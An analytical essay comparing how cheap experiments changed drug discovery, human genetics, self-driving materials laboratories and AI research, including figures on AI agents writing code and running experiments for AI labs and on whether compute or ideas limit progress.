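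Having several teams work on the same problem is better insurance against failure when they try different approaches. If they all use the same method, they may all fail for the same reason. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve their solutions to difficult statistical problems. Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions, perhaps because their members didn't all copy the same early success. The case for publishing failures still holds, because other teams can learn what to avoid and remain free to try different things.

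## What happened in fields where experiments became cheap?

Much cheaper experiments should greatly speed up a field held back by execution but change little in one held back by the choice of ideas, although scientists can sometimes make up for poor choices by trying more things. Drug discovery, human genetics and materials science offer a natural experiment, because some of their experiments became far cheaper within a few decades. The comparison is rough, since other things changed at the same time, but the three fields had strikingly different results.

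### Why new drugs became more expensive

Drug researchers acquired far better tools. According to Scannell and Bosley, combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related compounds at once, let a chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year over the course of the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's structure now takes less than a thousandth of the labour it took 50 years earlier. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein by a factor of ten.

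Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Drugs were also more likely to fail in human trials than in the 1970s. Failures make up most of the cost of each approved drug, so even free screening would have saved little unless it sent better candidates into trials.

The rise has several rival explanations. One is regulation. Drug Target Review reports that researchers from the 1950s to the 1970s could move quickly from the laboratory to tests in people, but later rules and ethical standards required much more work first and made the trials far more expensive. Another is that existing drugs are good, so a new blood pressure drug, for example, has to improve on the ones patients already take. A third is that earlier researchers used up the easy targets.

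Scannell and Bosley accept that such obstacles exist, but add that the tests may have become worse at predicting what happens in patients. When an animal or laboratory model predicts well, researchers use it to find good drugs, and then companies have little reason to keep working on that disease. Suppose researchers work on ten diseases, five with models that have a predictive validity of 0.8 and five with models at 0.2. Once they find good drugs for the first five and move on, the average validity of the models still in use falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although no model has changed. Even a much smaller fall could cancel out large gains in screening, as the earlier calculations showed.

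These explanations overlap. When regulators delayed tests in people, they also took away the most valid test, since "people are a pretty good model of people", as Scannell puts it in Drug Target Review. Researchers discovered every major class of antidepressants by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Losing good disease models is also one way of running out of easy targets. Nobody has measured the average validity of the models that companies used in 1950 and in 2010, so the decline in validity remains a hypothesis. Costs might also have risen even faster without the new tools. But testing far more candidates was not enough to make drug research more productive.

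### Choosing better targets

About half of all drug failures happen because the drug doesn't work, and about a quarter because it isn't safe, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*. A drug can act perfectly on its target, usually a protein, and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease, so companies should gain a lot from choosing targets better.

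Human genetics provides one way to do so. If people with a particular variant of a gene are more likely to have a disease, the protein made from that gene is probably involved in the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, looked for such evidence for 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They counted a pair as having genetic support if studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait.

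Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I, the first stage of human trials, to the market as those without it. In most areas of medicine the advantage was smallest in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and largest in Phases II and III, which test whether the drug works. This is the pattern to expect if genetic evidence identifies better targets rather than better molecules.

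About 10 per cent of programmes that enter human trials end in approval. If 7 per cent of them had genetic support, roughly the share in the full dataset, the chance of approval would be about 23 per cent with support and 9 per cent without it. A company would need on average between four and five supported programmes for each approved drug, or about 11 unsupported ones. The correlation between support and approval would still be only about 0.12, similar to the weak correlations for grant reviewers, because so few programmes have support. It therefore understates how useful the evidence is for the programmes that have it.

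Geneticists found most of this support after the drug programmes had begun, so companies can't have caused the advantage simply by putting more effort into supported programmes. However, *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that earlier evidence of this kind leaves it unclear how much companies would gain by using genetics to choose. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly answered this question in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, finding that genetic evidence about diseases caused by a single gene also predicted later success.

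Companies have barely used this genetic evidence. Among target and disease pairs in active trials, 4.8 per cent had genetic support, compared with 4.2 per cent of those that companies had dropped. Much of the evidence is recent, and when genetics prompted a drug programme, the first trial came 13 years after the discovery on average.

Even after a gene is linked to a disease, developing a drug takes much more work. Minikel and colleagues give the example of type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes that can cause diabetes on their own, 4 are targets of approved drugs. Scans of the whole genome linked another 862 genes to the disease, but only 3 of them are targets of approved drugs. Some of the rest may be hard to act on with a drug, and others may not have been tried yet.

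In 2011, the drug company AstraZeneca began choosing projects by judging whether each had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Its scientists reported in 2018 that the share of drug candidates that completed Phase III had risen from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

The improvement is large, but the evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison by the company itself. AstraZeneca had been doing worse than the industry average, so it would probably have improved somewhat anyway. A company can also raise its success rate by dropping every project that looks doubtful, including some that would have worked. Even so, being this selective can produce more successes from far fewer trials. Advancing 100 candidates with a 4 per cent success rate gives 4 successes, while advancing 25 with a 19 per cent rate gives nearly 5.

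### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

AI has made drug candidates easier to design, and their trial results are a newer test of what limits drug research. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I chiefly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. If AI has improved molecules but not the choice of targets, AI-discovered drugs should do unusually well in Phase I and about as well as other drugs in Phase II.

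The results so far fit this prediction. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites the best-known analysis, by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II. The most recent figures, from the drug-trial data company IQVIA, appear in Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Over the latest three years, AI-enabled programmes at small and emerging companies had a Phase I success rate of 75 per cent, substantially higher than that of similar companies' programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase III to analyse.

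All of these samples are small: if 4 of 10 drugs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent. The Phase I advantage also depends on the comparison. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical success rate of 40 to 65 per cent, while the American drug regulator, the FDA, says about 70 per cent of drugs move on from Phase I. IQVIA's comparison with similar companies is fairer than either. But critics cited in the same paper as the 40 to 65 per cent figure object that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The high success rate in Phase I may therefore come partly from choosing projects cautiously.

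The Phase II results are weak evidence about AI's ability to choose targets, because AI usually didn't choose them. In the largest share of the programmes that IQVIA analysed, AI designed a molecule, typically for a target that scientists already knew. One exception is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. AI both found its target and designed the molecule. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, patients in a 71-person Phase IIa trial tolerated the drug well and showed a dose-dependent improvement. This is encouraging, but larger trials often fail to confirm results from trials of this size.

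Other AI programmes have had problems with efficacy. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion found limited efficacy in its studies of the drug REC-994. Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that its approach would not work well. A better-designed molecule will not help much if its target has little effect on the disease.

Better results in Phase I save less than better results in later phases. To see why, suppose half of all candidates pass Phase I, a third of those pass Phase II, and 60 per cent of those pass Phase III, and that the three trials cost 1, 3 and 10 units.

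| Change | Candidates approved | Trial cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 42 units |
| Phase I success rises from 50% to 75% | 15% | 38 units |
| Phase II success rises from 33% to 50% | 15% | 33 units |
| Phase III success rises from 60% to 90% | 15% | 28 units |

Each change leads to 50% more approvals from the same number of candidates. But when more candidates pass Phase I, the company has to pay for more Phase II and Phase III trials, and most of those candidates still fail.

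As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives drug discovery as an example of a gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. Human trials are still expensive and take years, so AI can lower the trial cost per approved drug mainly by predicting which candidates will work in patients.

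### Candidate genes and whole-genome scans

Human genetics researchers did much better once they stopped choosing which genes to study. Until the mid-2000s, reading DNA was expensive, so they usually picked a candidate gene, one they had a biological reason to think might affect a disease. They then checked whether certain variants of it were more common in people with the disease.

The most popular candidate gene for depression was the one for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. It was a sensible choice because researchers believed serotonin played an important part in depression. One variant of the gene was also common and easy to measure. When attempts to repeat the early findings gave conflicting results, some researchers proposed that the variant mattered only in people who had been through stressful events.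 The best-known paper on this idea had been cited more than 8,000 times by 2018.

By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression and produced few robust findings, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. In 2019, geneticists ran a much stronger test of the 18 most-studied candidate genes, using several datasets of 62,138 to 443,264 people each. They used several measures of depression and also tested whether the genes had more effect in people who had experienced trauma or hardship.

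The team confirmed almost none of the earlier claims. For 16 of the genes, it could identify a variant that most researchers had studied. Only one of these variants had an effect on its own that passed the team's threshold, and that effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. None of the variants had a clearly different effect in people who had experienced trauma or hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One of them, the dopamine receptor gene DRD2, was linked to depression in one dataset but not in another.

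Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The 2019 team simulated this problem and found that, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random, it would almost certainly have detected any effects large enough for small studies to detect. The same data showed a strong effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about two-thirds.

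These failures came from poor experiments as well as poor choices. In 2018, the strongest known link between a single common variant and depression was so weak that researchers needed about 34,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The median sample in a review of 103 studies of how genes and environments interact was 345, which would give about a 6 per cent chance of detecting even that variant. By the usual standard, a variant with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, so a study this size could hardly distinguish a good choice of gene from a bad one.

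Researchers therefore got almost no useful feedback on their choices. Journals made this worse, because 96 per cent of the new findings in that review were positive, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to replicate earlier findings. Scientists who learn to judge ideas from results like these may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Cheap genotyping, which reads a person's variants at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome at once, made a different method possible, the genome-wide association study. Researchers compare people with and without a disease at millions of common variants, without picking any gene in advance. A million tests at the usual 5 per cent standard would give about 50,000 false positives if no variant had any effect. Geneticists therefore accept a link only if chance would produce one at least that strong less than five times in 100 million. This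 stricter standard reduces the expected number of false positives in a million tests to 0.05, but it requires huge samples.

The results have been much more reliable. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) combined data from 688,808 people with major depression and more than 4.3 million without it, in 29 countries. It found links to depression in 635 regions of the genome, nearly half of them new. The studies it combined had diagnosed depression in different ways, from clinical interviews to people's own reports. Researchers compared these methods in the European data and found that the links were consistent in 569 of 570 regions. Each variant has a tiny effect, and even a score that combines variants from across the genome explains at most 5.8 per cent of the differences in people's susceptibility to depression.

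The 2025 study also partly supports the experts' choices. In one of its main analyses, the gene with the strongest link to depression was DRD2, one of the 18 old candidates. A random list of 18 genes would include the strongest one only about once in 1,000 times, so this was probably not luck. DRD2 itself may not be responsible, though, because a neighbouring gene is about equally plausible. The links were also unusually common in genes that existing antidepressants act on. Experts seem to have had some idea of which biology mattered, but not enough to pick individual genes reliably, and their studies were too small to show which guesses were right.

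After a scan, scientists still have to choose which genes to study. The 2025 study lists 308 links to genes as high-confidence, and finding out what even one gene does in the brain can take years. The research on neglected genes showed that scientists often return to familiar genes at this point.

### Self-driving laboratories

Materials scientists often have too many possible experiments to run them all, even when each one is cheap. The properties of a new alloy or solar cell may depend on several ingredients and on the temperature and timing of each step. With ten settings for each of six variables, there are a million combinations.

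In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. The algorithm usually works by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict how well each untried combination will do and how uncertain each prediction is. It picks a combination that looks promising, or one whose prediction is uncertain enough to make it worth exploring. The robots run the experiment, the algorithm updates the model with the result, and the cycle repeats.

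Researchers can compare this method with random choice while keeping the equipment, goal and number of experiments the same. None of the studies of scientists' careers could isolate selection so cleanly. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that made comparisons of this kind and used two measures:

- The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs.
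- The enhancement factor is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments.

The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The reference method was usually random choice, though some studies used a regular grid, another algorithm or human experts. After 100 random experiments, the best result is typically in the top 0.7 per cent of all possible results. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 17 experiments to do as well.

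The enhancement factor was much less consistent. In one study the algorithm's result was 23 times as good as random choice, while in others it was only 1.1 or 1.2 times as good. This is partly because the possible gain differs between materials. If the best possible material is only 20 per cent better than the median one, even a perfect algorithm can't beat a typical random choice by more than 20 per cent.

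The algorithm's lead over random choice was largest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 in a problem with four variables. Random choice then began to catch up, because the order of experiments matters little once a laboratory has explored most of the possibilities. Good selection and many experiments can therefore partly substitute for each other here, as in the earlier example of the laboratory that could test all 50 of its ideas.

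Most of these comparisons were simulations in which the algorithm searched a table of experiments that people had already run. Real experiments are noisier and offer more possible settings, but the few direct tests also favoured algorithms. In one, a laboratory tried 85 ways of making perovskite films for solar cells. Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing films as a method that spread its experiments evenly. Researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison that their algorithm lost, so the median of 6 is probably somewhat too high.

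Random choice is also a weak baseline. A better test compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 expert chemists, using data from a chemical reaction with ten variables. The chemists got 15 per cent higher yields in the first five experiments, presumably because they knew more chemistry. But the algorithm learned more from the results, and by the fifteenth experiment it was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best possible conditions, which none of the chemists found.

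Algorithms can also benefit from scientific knowledge. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) describes algorithms that use information about a material's phases (the distinct structures it can form). After 100 rounds, the expected best results from two of these algorithms were 1.8 and 2 times as high as those from random choice. Algorithms that used phase information also did better in the long run than those that tested where their predictions were most uncertain.

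These studies all concern choosing experiments within a fixed problem. People decided which property to improve, which variables to change and how far to change them. If they left out an important ingredient, the algorithm couldn't find it. The studies show that choosing experiments well can be very valuable, but they don't test whether an algorithm can decide which materials are worth studying.

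A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to offer evidence about how AI affects materials scientists in a real company. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or the truth of its research, and asked for its withdrawal. The paper's findings are therefore not evidence for or against anything, though people may still come across them in older discussions.

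### Good tests and complete searches

Much of the contrast between these fields comes from whether the cheap test measures what researchers care about and whether they can test every possibility.

| | Drug screening | Genome-wide scans | Self-driving laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became cheap | Making and testing compounds | Measuring genetic variants | Making and measuring samples |
| Does the test measure what matters? | Often poorly | Yes, if the goal is to find links to disease | Usually |
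| Can researchers test everything? | No | Yes, for common variants | Rarely |
| Value of choosing well | High, but difficult | Low before the scan, high afterwards | High at first, then falling |

The quality of the test matters more than whether the search is complete. Suppose 20 genes out of 20,000 affect a disease, and researchers test them all with a method that detects every real effect but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other genes. They get about 1,000 false leads and 20 real ones, so 98 per cent of their leads are wrong. If following up a lead is expensive, they have gained little by testing everything. Genome-wide scans avoid this problem by using strict standards and very large samples, which cheap genotyping made affordable.

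A computer can list every possible pair of a drug target and a disease in seconds, but drug companies still have to choose which pairs to test, because nobody can afford millions of human trials. Minikel and colleagues counted 19,338 human genes and 769 diseases and conditions, which makes about 14.9 million possible pairs. Companies have taken only 16,808 of these, or about 0.1 per cent, as far as a Phase I trial.

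How good a test is also depends on the goal. A genome-wide scan is an excellent test of whether a variant is associated with a disease, but a much weaker test of whether a drug that acts on the gene will help patients, as the diabetes example showed. A self-driving laboratory may measure a film's efficiency very accurately, but a manufacturer also needs to know whether the film will last 20 years. The same cheap experiment can make choosing among ideas unnecessary for one purpose without making it any easier for another.

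Cheap experiments in one field can also improve choices in others. The cost of new drugs rose before 2010 despite billion-fold gains in sequencing speed, but cheaper ways of reading DNA gave geneticists much of the evidence that now helps identify better drug targets. About two-thirds of the genetically supported pairs of drug target and disease in Minikel and colleagues' data came from genome-wide scans, which do not require researchers to guess beforehand which genes matter.

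## What limits AI research: ideas, coding or computing power?

Coding and running experiments now take AI researchers less work because AI systems do much of both, but the experiments still use a great deal of computing power.

An improvement to an AI model usually begins as a proposed change, such as a new rule for adjusting the model during training. A researcher, or an AI agent working for one, writes the code and trains small models with and without the change. If the change helps, the team tests it on larger models to see whether it still does, and only then uses it in the next main training run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses AI in its own research, a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

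The small models are a cheap way to screen ideas, like the laboratory tests in drug discovery, and they too may predict the full-sized result poorly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a training run takes less than two minutes. But METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, points out that researchers at a leading company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they know whether a change has improved pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

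Experiments can take up most of an AI laboratory's computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, and the other 90 per cent went to experiments.

### How much of the work AI already does

The most detailed figures come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May of that year the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its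 quality.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The task involves some taste, since the model has to decide what to try next, but each attempt takes few resources and gives a clear result.

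By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since counting began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan is usually much shorter than the code that implements it.

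Finishing tasks faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap exists partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of some data far faster than before, even though it adds little to the project.

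Even the lower figure may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

As coding gets faster, other steps start to hold up research. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, a security measure in August 2026 gave some indication of the demand for computing power. In the week after the company restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Increased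 work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses for the computing power, though OpenAI doesn't say how valuable they were.

### Where past gains came from

Faster coding should speed up AI research a lot if most past progress came from small technical improvements, but it might help much less if that progress came from a few big ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that they needed 1/22,000 of the computing power to reach the same performance. They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements individually made the model less than twice as efficient.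 The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but together the improvements made the model only 7.9 times as efficient because their benefits overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then found two changes that became more valuable as models grew. One was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The other was a correction to how laboratories divide computing power between building a larger model and training it on more text. The table shows the estimated gains at the scale of leading models in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

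| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

These figures are extrapolations from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An LSTM might also scale better if researchers spent as many years tuning it as they have Transformers. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Some of the difference may come from better training data, which they didn't test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

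The value of the Transformer is hard to separate from the value of computing power. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because companies trained larger models, and it would have grown even without further good ideas. A laboratory that could afford only small models would have gained far less from the Transformer.

This also makes good ideas harder to recognise. Suppose change A doubles a model's efficiency at every scale, while change B makes it only 1.2 times as efficient in a small test, but that multiple grows 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in computing power. A laboratory that adopts whichever change does better in the small test will choose A. With a million times the computing power, A still doubles efficiency, while B makes the model nearly 14 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas could even make small models worse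 and large ones better.

The NanoGPT speedrun seems to contradict the finding that a few big ideas matter most. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known method, together made training about 21 times as fast, which is 89 per cent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Ideas that contestants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast, compared with 3 times for ideas they adapted and 1.6 times for ideas they invented.

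The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The speedrun began years after the invention of the Transformer, so every contestant already had the most valuable idea in Gundlach and colleagues' table. The contest also uses a small model, so its results understate the value of ideas that work best at large scale. Contestants invented Muon, for example, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training) that cut the training time by 21 per cent. Developers of much larger models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2, later adopted it. Contestants can also save time by using their chips better, which Gundlach and colleagues don't count. Some of the ideas that contestants easily borrowed may also have been hard to invent.

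### Easy and hard improvements

AI agents have begun to set records in the speedrun too, but METR classified none of the first four as deep. That is weak evidence about agents, since most recent human records aren't deep either. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain what would happen if agents could find only some kinds of improvement. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree:

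share of apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. People can reach all the apples. Suppose agents can reach only 40 per cent of them but find those five times as fast as people do for the same money.

| Amount spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
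|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 37% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The agents are ahead until spending reaches about $4,400, when people overtake them because the agents have picked nearly everything they can reach. Running an agent for twice as long is therefore much less useful than hiring a second person. In this example, the best plan is to spend about $2,000 on agents and the rest on people. That $2,000 replaces about $2,900 of human work, a worthwhile but modest saving.

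A better AI model raises λ and brings another burst of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that relatively few improvements in pre-training are within agents' reach, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive, though they haven't measured this. Their model leaves out the cost of experiments and assumes a fixed number of improvements, although one person's discovery can create new easy ones for agents to find. It defines an easy improvement as one that agents can find, so it doesn't explain whether they miss the others for lack of taste or for some other reason.

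METR tested the idea by measuring how much a laboratory could spend on agents in the NanoGPT speedrun before people became the better value. From interviews with two of the most active contestants, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, to make training 1 per cent faster. In six long runs starting from a March 2026 record, people became the better value once spending on agents reached somewhere between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation that looked like progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, which fits the prediction that better models can get further.

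Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's runs, though METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search in a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. Over two weeks, agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using some 14,000 hours on advanced AI chips. They cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. Agents can therefore beat people at this kind of search with little human labour but a lot of computing power.

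### Ideas that shrink when retested

Most ideas for improving AI models fail, but nobody has a good estimate of how many, because laboratories rarely publish their failures. Cunningham and Shetty describe a small example, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to improve the training of a small language model. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20 (3 per cent), which together made training about 11 per cent more efficient. This success rate is for one agent making small adjustments to code that an expert had already tuned, so people choosing larger projects may succeed more or less often.

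Even ideas published as successes often turn out to be less useful than they seemed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, which had been the standard choice for years. They list ten published claims of faster training, including eight that a new optimiser is twice as fast as AdamW. In their own tests, none was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

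Much of the exaggeration came from poor comparisons, as researchers had often tuned the new optimiser carefully and AdamW badly. Wen and colleagues showed that changing one setting in a widely used recipe could make AdamW twice as fast, enough to account for a new optimiser's claimed doubling of speed. Stopping a test early can also mislead, because the optimiser that is ahead halfway through training sometimes finishes behind.

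Older studies found the same problem in earlier methods. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 retest in which unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speed-ups, and a 2023 retest in which a well-tuned AdamW remained competitive. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 study as evidence that many LSTM variants brought little benefit.

But a good idea can also look worse than it is if the retest is poor. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that, with settings adjusted by a consistent rule as models grew, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of the decline that Wen and colleagues found may therefore come from how they set up the larger tests rather than from the optimisers. Similarly, researchers studying candidate genes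 for depression learned little from weak experiments about whether they had chosen well. Agents that can thoroughly tune both methods in a comparison might improve AI researchers' judgement as well as save them time.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

A laboratory short of computing power could hire more researchers, or use more AI agents, to design and choose its experiments more carefully. Labour and computing power are substitutes if this works well, and complements if every good idea still needs a large experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to determine which they are by using the spending of four AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek).

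Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A value above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes, and a value below 1 means that they are complements. When they measured computing power directly, they got 2.58. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of a leading model, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

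The same spending can support either answer. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory with a fixed staff buys 400 times as much of it. The laboratory seems very willing to use computing power in place of labour, and the elasticity is about 2.6. But if its main models have also grown 400-fold, it can run only as many full-sized experiments as before, and each one costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory hasn't switched from experiments to researchers at all despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

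Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing power. A different calculation lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

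What limits AI research depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at one-thousandth of full size are reliable, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them in place of one full-sized experiment, and careful researchers can do a great deal with limited computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small tests work well for most minor improvements. They are least reliable for ideas whose value grows with scale, and those ideas have produced most of the measured gains.

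### Is progress mostly incremental?

Anthropic argues that AI could drive much of the progress in AI even if it never develops good research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer "arrive years apart". The rest of the time, researchers make models larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. People could then set directions for far more projects than they can manage today. Anthropic also thinks AI may acquire taste, and cites Claude's improving results in a test of choosing the next step in a research session.

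The strongest evidence against this argument is how much the rare ideas contributed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything except the two changes that depend on scale made models only 2.6 times as efficient over 11 years, or about 9 per cent a year. That is probably too low for incremental work as a whole, since it leaves out data and better use of chips. The 31-fold improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun took less than two years and came mostly from small or borrowed ideas. Both sides could be right, because incremental work may produce most of the progress in a typical year but less over a decade than one idea like the Transformer.

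Incremental work also requires choosing which changes deserve an expensive test. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 30 would help a full-sized model. A small test costs $100 and a large one $100,000. The small test detects all 30 good changes but also wrongly passes 5 per cent of the others, so about 78 changes go on to large tests, at a cost of nearly $8 million. Making the small tests free would save $100,000. If better tests or better judgement cut the share of bad changes that pass to 1 per cent, the saving would be nearly $4 million.

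Anthropic's argument is therefore most convincing for work that researchers can test at full scale with little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster, because agents can try thousands of changes and keep whatever works. It is least convincing for new model designs, where each serious test takes a lot of computing power and a small one may lead researchers to reject the best idea.

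## Can AI systems choose problems and experiments as well as experts do?

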